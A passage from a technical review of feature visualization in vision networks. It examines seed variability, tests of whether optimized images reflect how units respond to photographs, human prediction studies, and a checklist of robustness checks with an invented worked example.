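This fits Bladon and Bent's observation that same-seed runs for the face area took different paths but still ended with something like a face. It also means that the differences between the published images from their five seeds reflect both the starting image and rounding. Printing a few repeats of one seed beside the other runs would have shown how much of the variation rounding alone can produce.

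### Six runs from the same noise

Carloni's experiment appears to provide this missing comparison. He ran six optimizations for each class from the same initial noise image, with the same settings, and published the results for eight classes. The images still differed. He describes this as inherent variability in gradient-based procedures, which persisted "even after setting a fixed seed for all the random processes and scripts".

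Gradient ascent has no such inherent variability. In the 2009 experiments by Erhan and colleagues, only the starting image was random. Carloni's program had at least two more random elements. It shifted the image by a random amount, 26 pixels in his main example, and it used stochastic clipping, which normally replaces pixel values outside the permitted range with random values inside it. The program made these random choices throughout the run.

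Whether the random shifts were the same in all six runs depends on when the program set the seed. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers. If a script sets it once and then performs six runs, the second run continues the sequence where the first one stopped, so its shifts are different. According to PyTorch's guide, a user must set the seed again before each call to get the same random numbers. Carloni doesn't report whether he reset the seed before each run, so his result has two possible explanations.

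| Seed set again before each run | Deterministic GPU operations | What can still differ between the six runs |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Random shifts, clipped values and rounding |
| Yes | No | Rounding |
| No | Yes | Random shifts and clipped values |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing, on the same machine with the same software |

Running the program in all four ways would separate the causes. The thesis has results from only one of the four, and we don't know whether it was the first or the second.

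The clipping might even have removed much of the shared starting image. Carloni started from normally distributed noise and clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If the noise had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 66% of its values were outside that range, and clipping at the first step would have replaced them with new random numbers. Six runs with different random numbers would then have shared little of their starting image.

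Carloni treats the variety as "a feature to exploit" because the different images help a viewer explore what a class output has learned. But he doesn't report the activations, so some of the six images may simply be weaker results. His procedure also has no diversity term, so all six runs may show the same aspect of what activates the output.

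## Whether the images match the network's behaviour on photographs

Repeating runs and changing settings can show whether the optimization keeps finding the same image, but not how the unit responds to photographs. For example, the stable images for ordinary object classes in *Human-aligned Deep Learning* were easy to recognize, but the features in them might not be the ones that drive the class outputs on photographs.

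Two units can produce the same feature visualization but respond very differently to photographs. In an invented example, units A and B each take a single number x between 0 and 1 as input. Unit A's activation rises from 0 to only 0.02 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then reaches 1 at x = 1. Unit B's activation rises from 0 to 0.98 over the first half of the range, then reaches 1 at x = 1. Gradient ascent takes both units to x = 1 from every start, so trying many seeds and step sizes would give the same image and activation for both. If photographs lie near x = 0.5, they barely activate unit A but almost fully activate unit B. Real units could differ in the same way, since optimized images often activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do.

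### Following an image through the network

An image optimized for the "cat" output and a photograph of a cat may both raise that output, but through different neurons. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed a check for this in *Don't trust your eyes*. If the optimized image shows what drives the output on photographs, it should produce activations in the earlier layers similar to those produced by photographs of cats. They applied the check to GoogLeNet's class outputs because these, unlike hidden units, have labels that show which photographs each should respond to.

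For any two images and any layer, they computed Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations for each image from lowest to highest and then correlates the ranks. They averaged it over three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class (s_same), two photographs of different classes (s_diff), and a visualization with a photograph of its own class (s_vis). The score for a layer is

(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

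The score is 1 if the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if photographs of the class have a correlation of 0.30 with each other, 0.20 with photographs of other classes and 0.22 with the visualization, the score is 0.2.

Geirhos and colleagues chose ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization* with 512 steps, a fifth of the original number. They left out photographs that the network misclassified. They computed only a sample of the correlations because the full set would have taken about 1,800 years.

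The score stayed close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In a poster on the work, Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes visualizations "along very different paths" from photographs in those earlier layers. They accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. The low score in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, is a more serious problem.

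Two other measures of similarity, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues don't report repeating the check with other regularizers or numbers of steps, so their paper doesn't show whether the result depends on those optimization settings.

The researchers tested whether the low scores arise simply because visualizations are unlike the photographs the network learned from. They recomputed the two bounds with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes but is somewhat harder for networks, and from NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result. However, this control compares unfamiliar photographs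 with each other, not with ImageNet photographs. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer control. If the drawings scored as low as the visualizations, a low score would be weaker evidence that an image is misleading.

The measure also gives every activation in a layer equal weight, and the largest layer has 802,816 of them. It compares activations position by position, so an image covered in cats' eyes can have a lower correlation because it has eyes where photographs have fur or background, even if the eyes excite the output in the usual way. Many of the activations may also not matter to the output. Görgün and colleagues give an example from ResNet-50 in which one channel responds to an animal's ears and another to the background, but only the ear channel contributes to the neuron they were studying. Weighting each activation by its contribution, as they do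 in their method, would make the check more informative.

*Feature Accentuation* reports a similar test that does vary the settings. Conventional visualizations again produced activations unlike those for photographs. Accentuations start from a photograph, with a penalty for moving away from its activations in an early layer, and they produced activations much like those for photographs. Without the penalty, the activations of images that started from a photograph drifted towards those of conventional visualizations. With a very strong penalty, the image stays so close to the original photograph that it can pass the test while revealing almost nothing about the unit.

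At intermediate strengths, accentuations were on average closer to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other. The researchers call these images "supernatural". To see how this can happen, suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a pattern common to the class and an unrelated pattern of equal variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, but an image with only the common pattern has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with each of them. An image that scores higher than real photographs may therefore exaggerate what they share rather than be typical of the class.

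The check tests the natural-behaviour claim. A low score is not evidence against the activation claim, and even the content claim can still be true, because cat-like shapes might excite the output by an unusual route. A high score does not prove the natural-behaviour claim. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, although the unit does not respond to the cow.

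### What the highest and lowest points can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could conclude if the optimization worked perfectly. Their theorem concerns a function f that turns an input, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. A user learns which inputs give the highest and lowest activations and what those activations are, then applies some rule to predict f for every other input.

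One rule is always available, which is to guess halfway between the highest and lowest activations. Its error is never more than half the range. The theorem states that, for several broad classes of function, no rule is guaranteed to do better. For every rule and every f in the class, there is another function in the class with the same four facts, for which the rule's largest error is at least

(f_max − f_min) / 2

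Units A and B show why. They share their highest and lowest points, but their activations at x = 0.5 are 0.02 and 0.98, so any single prediction there is wrong by at least 0.48 for one of them. The functions in the proof have flat stretches that raise this minimum error to exactly half the range.

| What the user knows about the function | What the four facts guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No better than the halfway guess |
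| It consists of linear pieces, or it only ever rises or only ever falls | No better than the halfway guess |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | The largest error can still be a quarter of the range |
| Its steepness has a known limit | Useful only if the limit is low enough |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | Not enough in general |
| It is linear plus a constant with one input, or it never changes | The whole function |

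For every class in the first three rows, the user can't even reliably tell whether a new input's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

Whether optimized images can distinguish two linear functions of several inputs depends on the regularizer. Suppose f = 3x₁ − x₂ + 1 and g = x₁ − 3x₂ + 3, ignoring the limits on activation. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 1, each function has its highest value, 4, at (1, 0) and its lowest, 0, at (0, 1), so the optimized images are the same for both, even though f is 3 and g is 1 at (1, 1). If the program fixes the norm instead of limiting each pixel, the best images for f and g point along (3, −1) and (1, −3), which shows that the functions differ. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization can help in this way, which agrees with Erhan and colleagues' preference for a fixed norm over limits on individual pixels. It works because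 the user already knows that the function is linear.

The theorem assumes that the optimizer finds the true maximum and minimum, so its conclusion holds even with more restarts or better step sizes. Collecting several peaks doesn't necessarily help either, since two functions can share their five highest peaks and still differ near them. By the same argument, the photographs that activate a unit most can't guarantee good predictions for other photographs. The theorem rules out only a general guarantee for the natural-behaviour or exclusivity claim based on extreme inputs alone. It still allows for learning about a unit by measuring its activation on many ordinary photographs, and it doesn't imply that any particular visualization is misleading.

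Training on photographs may produce units whose behaviour at their maximum is a good guide to their behaviour on other inputs, even though other units are mathematically possible. The theorem by Geirhos and colleagues does cover networks that minimize their average error on some set of data, but the data can be chosen to suit the proof, so little follows about training on ImageNet. The theorem also concerns the error at the worst input, which need not look like a photograph. They acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, but argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, and that nobody yet knows how often it does. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations no longer reflect its behaviour on photographs.

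Researchers looked for evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret in practice, using 84 GoogLeNet units that already had human test scores. They started optimization from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less at the beginning of the run tended to have higher human scores (a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score). But how far the whole run strayed from a straight line showed no relation to the scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

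### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Experiments with people test whether a viewer who has studied a unit's images can predict its response to particular photographs, which is a narrower question than the theorem addresses. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test for hidden units. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a GoogLeNet channel and nine that produce its lowest activations. They then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel strongly. One came from the most activating photographs in a collection of 50,000 and the other from the least activating, so the task was as easy as the researchers could make it.

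In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 channels. They were right 82% (±4 percentage points) of the time with optimized references and 92% (±2) with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

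Optimized images therefore carry information about strongly activating photographs, though less than other photographs do. This gives some support to the natural-behaviour claim at the extremes of a unit's range. The comparison favours photographs in one respect, because the reference photographs came from the same extreme group as the photographs in the question. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right comparison because people usually want explanations of how units behave on natural images.

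A second experiment, with ten experts and 13 other participants, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for optimized images and 73% for photographs. With nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating images, accuracy rose to 72% for optimized images and 91% for photographs. The other participants did about as well as the experts. The gain from extra optimized images doesn't show that restarts help, since the program had optimized each set of nine jointly, with a diversity term. With all 18 reference images, accuracy for optimized images was also ten points lower than in the first experiment, even though the format and some of the channels were the same, so neither figure is a fixed property of the method.

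Papers often illustrate feature visualization with unusually clear units, so Borowski and colleagues compared nine hand-picked channels with 36 random ones. Participants were slightly more accurate on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not statistically significant for either kind of reference image alone. It was significant when both kinds were combined (p = 0.035). Choosing clear units probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, but it can't account for most of the participants' success.

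The optimized reference images activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization when the activations matched, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly showed any meaningful features, so using fewer steps would not have easily fixed the mismatch.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

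A person can choose the right photograph without knowing what in it excites the unit. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will usually choose correctly. Supporters of optimized images have argued that these images distinguish what excites a unit from what merely appears alongside it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim by covering parts of photographs.

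Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the channel's activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The task is directly relevant to the content claim, which requires that the visible feature itself raises the activation.

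The researchers recruited 323 people online, and 50 in each of five conditions passed the checks for attention and effort. They tested 18 GoogLeNet channels, and two of the researchers also did every trial.

| Nine reference images | Online participants | The two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four optimized images | 67% | 68% |
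| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

For the online participants, only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Optimized images helped people identify what caused the activation, but no more than photographs did. People scored 60% without references because important objects tend to stand out. Always choosing the copy with the less varied region covered gave the right answer 63% of the time, and so did choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible.

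Participants who saw optimized reference images also agreed with each other less than those who saw photographs. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.14, compared with 0.33. Viewers apparently saw different features in the same optimized images, which is a problem for the content claim even when every seed produces the same image.

The test has limited resolution. A large square may cover both the eye and the muzzle of a dog. In some trials the two copies produced nearly the same activation, and accuracy tended to be higher when the difference in activation was larger. A smaller or better-shaped cover might therefore reveal an advantage that this experiment missed.

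### Newer networks and harder photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for about 84 units from each of nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. They adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each network, so that the optimized images activated their units to a comparable degree. They made no optimized images for vision transformers because they found no generally accepted method for doing so.

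Photographs helped participants more than optimized images did in every network where the two were compared. Adversarial training narrowed the gap, as expected given the clearer images such networks produce. Participants did significantly better with optimized images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from an ordinary one, but photographs still helped them more.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by taking the photographs in the question from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy with optimized images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. These harder photographs still activate the unit more than nearly all others do, so the earlier experiments support the natural-behaviour claim only for the most extreme photographs. The distribution of activations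 had a single peak and a smooth tail, so there was no sign that the harder photographs belonged to a separate kind of response.

Even accuracy in the easy task may overstate what people learned from the strongly activating references. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced those references with photographs from the middle of the activation ranking, which give almost no information about what excites a unit. They left the weakly activating references in place. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could apparently rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references, a strategy some participants in the 2020 experiments had described using.

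This can change how networks compare. The 2023 study reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 scored further above the new controls, by about 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. Colin and colleagues ran the control with photographs, so it is unknown how much elimination contributed to the scores for optimized images.

One study used two tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. They either clicked where they thought a feature would be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The study covered six vision transformers and features from sparse autoencoders, and its analysis included 377 participants. Everyone saw a MACO image (optimized with the strengths of its component waves held fixed) together with nine photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active, so the study can't be used to measure how much the optimized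 image contributed.

One result suggests that an explanation can seem clear without being reliable. Participants were most confident when describing features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels. Yet of the six networks, DINOv2 had the lowest score for locating features, and participants' descriptions of its features agreed with each other the least.

There is little evidence that newer optimized images outperform photographs. The human test in which VITAL beat MACO compared two visualization methods with each other. Accentuations did slightly better than the most activating photograph when tested on image crops unlike that photograph. Such crops test the natural-behaviour claim more strictly than the extreme photographs used in 2020, and the result suggests that an optimized image can add something when it starts from a real photograph and stays close to it. However, each accentuation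 also contained much of the photograph it was compared with.

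## Robustness checks that a paper should report

Readers can judge how much an image depends on its settings only if the researchers report them. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much reporting varies.

| Item | *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* | *SALVE* | Bladon and Bent | Shinkle and Lescroart | Zhu and Cangelosi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Five, in the code | Not reported | Five, listed | Not reported | Not reported |
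| Starting image | Made by the model with the unit strengthened | Random noise | Not reported | Noise in the main text, grey or near-black in the supplement | Random Fourier coefficients |
| Optimizer and step size | Adam, 0.05 | Gradient ascent, no step size | Not reported | Adam, 0.01 | Gradient ascent, no step size |
| Steps | 100 | "A fixed number" | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Regularizer strength | All weights and ranges | Some ranges, no penalty weights | Penalty weight | Ranges of the random changes | Types only |
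| Choice of published images | Selected examples, better of two noise settings | Not reported | All 35, with one replaced | Not reported | Three named classes and some random ones; no rule for channels |
| Code | Released | Promised | Not reported | Released | Not reported |

These example papers are not a representative sample. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* comes closest to full disclosure, but its figures show "selected" images without explaining how they were selected.

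Leaving out one item can make another useless. Bladon and Bent list their seeds, but a seed helps only someone who has the program that turns it into a starting image. Zhu and Cangelosi compare architectures using their images and attribute the diffuse pictures from a vision transformer to how it combines information from the whole image. Without the step size or the activations, readers can't tell whether the pictures are diffuse because the optimization hadn't finished. The same paper does list the step size, penalty weight and number of steps for its adversarial examples.

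Some researchers save space by reporting settings by reference. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) reports using the default random changes in version 0.1.8 of Lucent, a visualization library. Readers can look up those defaults but not the seeds. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) refers readers to the original MACO paper for every setting except the number of steps, which is 512.

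### Eight checks in order

Full disclosure lets others repeat a run, but it doesn't show that the interpretation is right. The following checks test the interpretation, and each applies to different claims.

| Check | Claims it tests | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and settings before the first run | All four | The claim may have been fitted to the images |
| 2. Run many seeds | Content, exclusivity | The unit also responds to something without the claimed feature |
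| 3. Vary one setting at a time, then several together | Content, exclusivity | The feature may depend on a setting, or a setting may hide another response |
| 4. Publish all runs or a random sample | Content, exclusivity | Readers may see patterns that the researchers left out |
| 5. Ask people who don't know the unit to label the images | Content | The researchers' expectations may have supplied the label |
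| 6. Measure the distance between images in a stated feature space | Content | The image may reflect the seed more than the unit |
| 7. Compare the activation with that of the strongest photographs | Activation, natural behaviour | A weak image may be a failed run, and a very strong one may be unlike normal input |
| 8. Test the claim on new photographs | Content, exclusivity, natural behaviour | The feature doesn't drive the unit, or other things do too |

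The first check requires a claim that an image could disprove. For example, "this channel responds to wheels" needs a rule for what counts as a wheel and how high an activation must be to count as a response. The researcher should choose the settings by running tests on other units.

Selection can begin during calibration, as it did in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*. The researchers started with 60 units and continued with the 12 whose starting images looked most promising. They tuned the remaining settings on those 12 by eye, so the settings may suit units that already gave clear pictures. They also ran every later comparison with and without added noise and reported the better result for each unit. Reporting both results would avoid inflating the success rate. If a meaningless picture looks recognizable 10% of the time under each condition, and the two are independent, the better of the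 two will look recognizable 19% of the time.

### How many restarts are enough

Suppose a fraction p of all possible restarts would produce an image that activates the unit strongly but lacks the claimed feature. One such image counts against an exclusivity claim but only weakens a content claim, since the unit could respond to both the claimed feature and something else.

The chance that n independent restarts all agree with the claim is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

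p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Restarts, none contradicting the claim | 95% upper bound on the contradiction rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, so five seeds are weak evidence even if every picture looks the same. Bladon and Bent stopped at five because they had only one consumer graphics card. For the face area, they published four of the five original images, which alone would give a bound of 53%. They state that all five showed facial features, which lowers the bound to 45%.

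A single contradiction doesn't make the calculation useless. With one contradiction in n runs, the bound is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For one in 30, this gives 15%. A researcher who dropped the odd image and counted 29 agreeing runs would report about 10%.

Runs that end with a low activation neither support nor contradict the claim, so the researcher should exclude them using a threshold chosen in advance and report how many were excluded. If five of 30 runs fall below the threshold and the other 25 agree, the bound is 11%, and it applies only to runs that pass the threshold.

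The restarts also have to be independent. Images optimized together using a diversity term don't count as separate restarts, and neither do runs from the same seed that differ only through rounding.

Even a low bound applies only to restarts with the same settings and the same kind of starting image, not to everything the unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to cats and cars, but only 0.1% of noise images lie in the basin of attraction that leads to a car. Thirty restarts would have a 97% chance of producing no cars. Cars could still make up a third of the photographs that activate the unit strongly, because the size of the basin doesn't depend on how common cars are.

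### Changing the settings

A basic set of variations would include halving and doubling the step size, doubling the number of steps, switching off each regularizer in turn, and changing the coordinates and the starting image. Each variation needs several seeds. If the claimed feature disappears, the new image's activation helps to show whether the image is another pattern the unit responds to or the result of a failed run.

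*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* tests the effect of the starting image. For all 12 units, starting from random noise gave fragmented or noisy pictures, while starting from an image that the model had generated with the unit strengthened gave more coherent ones. The recognizable content therefore depended on the starting image. Starting from such a generated image needs particular care, because strengthening a unit shows what it causes later in the network, which may differ from what activates it, and the optimized image could keep some of those downstream effects.

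For at least one feature, optimized images consistently showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, but images generated by strengthening the feature had no consistent diagonal. The optimization must have added the strokes or at least arranged them. Publishing each starting image beside its result would let readers make this comparison for every unit.

Changing one setting at a time can miss interactions between settings. In the same study, a penalty on extreme values changed one feature's picture from a muddy crowd to cables, but only when the program added no noise at each step. Someone who had tested the penalty only with noise would have concluded that it made no difference.

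Testing every combination is rarely practical, since six settings with three values each give 729. The researcher can instead draw 30 combinations at random, each with a new seed. The bound from the previous section then applies to the whole set of combinations. If none of the 30 runs contradicts the claim, then with 95% confidence, at most 9.5% of runs with randomly drawn combinations and seeds would contradict it. This is usually more informative than running 30 seeds under one favoured combination, although it doesn't cover values outside the chosen ranges.

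### Which images to publish

Researchers disagree about which run to show. Erhan and colleagues kept the strongest runs for their main figures, while Bladon and Bent recommend choosing by inspection. Either rule can exclude runs that contradict the claim, and readers need to know how common those runs are.

A paper can print its clearest image at full size, say that it is the clearest, and put the image and activation from every run in a supplement. If there is room for only four images, they should come from the first four seeds on a list written beforehand. Shinkle and Lescroart put their images for single small volumes of brain tissue in an online viewer, so readers can look at places that the paper doesn't discuss.

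### Labels from people who don't know the unit

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn of confirmation bias when researchers train a direction in activation space to detect a concept they have chosen. A researcher looking for "car" will easily see a car in the visualization. Directions found without a chosen concept usually get closer scrutiny, because researchers have to work out what they mean.

The people labelling the images should not know which unit or settings produced them, or what answer is expected. They can first describe what they see in their own words and then choose from a list. Researchers should mix the images with others from different units and, ideally, from a network with random weights.

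Suppose 20 people each see a unit's images and choose one of four labels. If each guesses independently with a one-in-four chance of being right, nine or more will choose the correct label only 4% of the time. The wrong labels have to be plausible, or the test is too easy. If the correct label is "wheel", the wrong ones should be labels like "clock face" and "umbrella" rather than "grass".

Work by Yamauchi and colleagues illustrates how little a plausible label can prove. Their program explains a classifier's decision by optimizing an image for the six neurons that contributed most, then searches a list written for that class for phrases that match the image. On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, the chosen phrases scored 0.238 on an automatic measure of how well text fits an image, compared with 0.231 for phrases drawn at random from the same list.

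*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* relies on the researchers' own judgment, on the grounds that there is no accepted measure of how interpretable an image is to people. That is a fair reason not to report a single interpretability score, but a labelling test doesn't need such a measure. It only counts how often people who don't know the expected answer give it.

### Distances between images

Labels can hide large differences, since two very different pictures might both get the label "wheel". A numerical distance between the pictures gives a second measure of how much the runs vary. The researcher should name the network and layer used to compute the distance.

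The distance also needs something to compare it with. A simple design uses the same seeds for every unit and compares two averages:

- the distance between images of one unit made with different seeds
- the distance between images of different units made with the same seed

If the distance between visualizations of the same unit from different seeds is 0.2, and the distance between visualizations of different units is 0.6, the unit determines most of what the measure detects. If both distances are about 0.4, the seed matters as much as the unit.

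Using the same seeds for every unit also exposes patterns that come from the initialization. While generating starting images for *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, the researchers saw a house-like shape for one channel. The same shape appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed, so it had nothing to do with the channel. Someone who had looked only at that channel might have called it a house detector.

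### Comparing the result with photographs

For the activation claim, the researcher compares the image with the photographs that produce the highest activations in a large collection. The paper should give the size of the collection, because a larger one will usually contain a photograph with a higher activation. It should also give a typical activation and a high percentile of the activations, which depend less on a single unusual photograph.

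This check can catch failed runs that look acceptable. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualizations of one feature showed human figures at two of the three stages of image generation examined, with activations of up to 6.7 and 3.4. At the third stage, the activation reached only 1.8 and the pictures were plain and resembled the starting image, so they are poor evidence that the feature responds to something different at that stage.

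Yamauchi and colleagues built a related check into their method, testing whether the classifier gave an optimized image the same label as the photograph it was meant to explain. A ResNet-50 did so 92% of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11% of the time. When they optimized features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the transformer's own neurons, the figure rose to 99%. They treat a low score as a warning that the explanation may be unreliable.

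Passing this check doesn't establish that the visualization reflects how the network behaves on natural images. To evaluate that, a researcher can compare how earlier layers process the visualization and photographs, and should test the claim on photographs that weren't used to form it.

Those photographs have to separate the claimed feature from whatever usually accompanies it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show why ordinary test photographs may not be enough. They trained linear classifiers on a ResNet-50's activations to detect 148 concepts, such as "car" and "horse". They then trained a second set whose "car" examples were all car-free scenes that the first classifier had mistaken for cars. The second set still detected the intended concepts with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first.

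The feature visualization for the ordinary "car" direction contained roads and vegetation, suggesting that backgrounds might influence the direction. The researchers then replaced the backgrounds in the test images with random scenes that didn't contain the concept. Average accuracy for the ordinary directions fell from 83% to 55%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. For directions trained to match the outlines of objects, it fell only from 63% to 59%.

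Some of the drop may come from the editing itself, since a horse pasted into a kitchen looks odd in several ways. Pasting the horse into a different pasture would show how much. With that control, the method is a good way to test other units. Testing a claim about wheels, for example, requires photographs of wheels away from streets, of streets without wheels, and with the wheels covered.

### A completed template

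The following report is for an invented unit, channel 212 in a classifier of street photographs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claims | Content: spoked wheels raise the activation. Exclusivity: little else does |
| Fixed beforehand | Claims, settings and thresholds; settings tuned on 20 other channels |
| Settings | Adam, step size 0.05, 2,000 steps, Fourier coordinates, random shifts of up to 8 pixels, grey start with faint noise, seeds 1–30; code and software versions released |
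| Contradiction | Activation above 6, a level that 0.1% of photographs exceed, and at least two of three labellers see no wheel |
| Restarts | 28 of 30 above 6; 27 show wheels and one an umbrella; upper bound on contradictions 16% |
| Other settings | 30 random combinations: 26 above 6, all with wheels; four failed runs |
| Images | All 60 in the supplement; the main figure shows seeds 1–4 |
| Labels | 15 of 20 people chose "wheel" from four labels; guessing would give about 5 |
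| Distance | Cosine distance in the preceding layer: 0.2 between seeds, 0.6 between channels |
| Activation | Median of the 28 successful runs 14; strongest of 1 million photographs 9 |
| New photographs | Covering the wheel lowers the median from 5.0 to 1.0; covering an equal area elsewhere lowers it to 4.6. Of the 200 strongest, 46 show an umbrella and no wheel |
| Result | Content claim supported; exclusivity claim rejected |

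The umbrella appeared in only one of the 28 successful restarts, and a researcher looking for the clearest wheel would have left it out. Yet umbrellas without wheels make up 23% of the new photographs that activate the channel most strongly. The channel may respond to lines that radiate from a point. That would be a new claim, and testing it requires a different set of photographs because these ones suggested it.

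### Surveys of thousands of units

The full procedure takes too long to run on every unit in a large network. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* puts the time to visualize a feature at about a minute on a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, 30 restarts for each of 5,000 units would take 2,500 hours.

A faster survey could run each unit twice, using the same two seeds for every unit, which takes about 167 hours. A program can then measure the distance between each unit's two images and compare the activations they produce with the activation from the strongest photograph. Units whose images differ greatly, or activate them only weakly, get a warning instead of a label.

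Two runs will miss many problems. If a fifth of a unit's restarts produce a second pattern, two runs will differ only 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The researcher should therefore also pick 60 units at random, before seeing any images, and run the full procedure on them. Thirty restarts for each unit would add 30 hours, plus the time for the other settings and the labelling.

If all 60 labels hold up, the same formula gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the share of units in the survey whose labels would fail the full procedure. If six fail, the survey should report that about one label in ten is probably wrong and that it can't identify which ones. A reader who wants to rely on a particular unit's label would still have to run the full set of checks on that unit.
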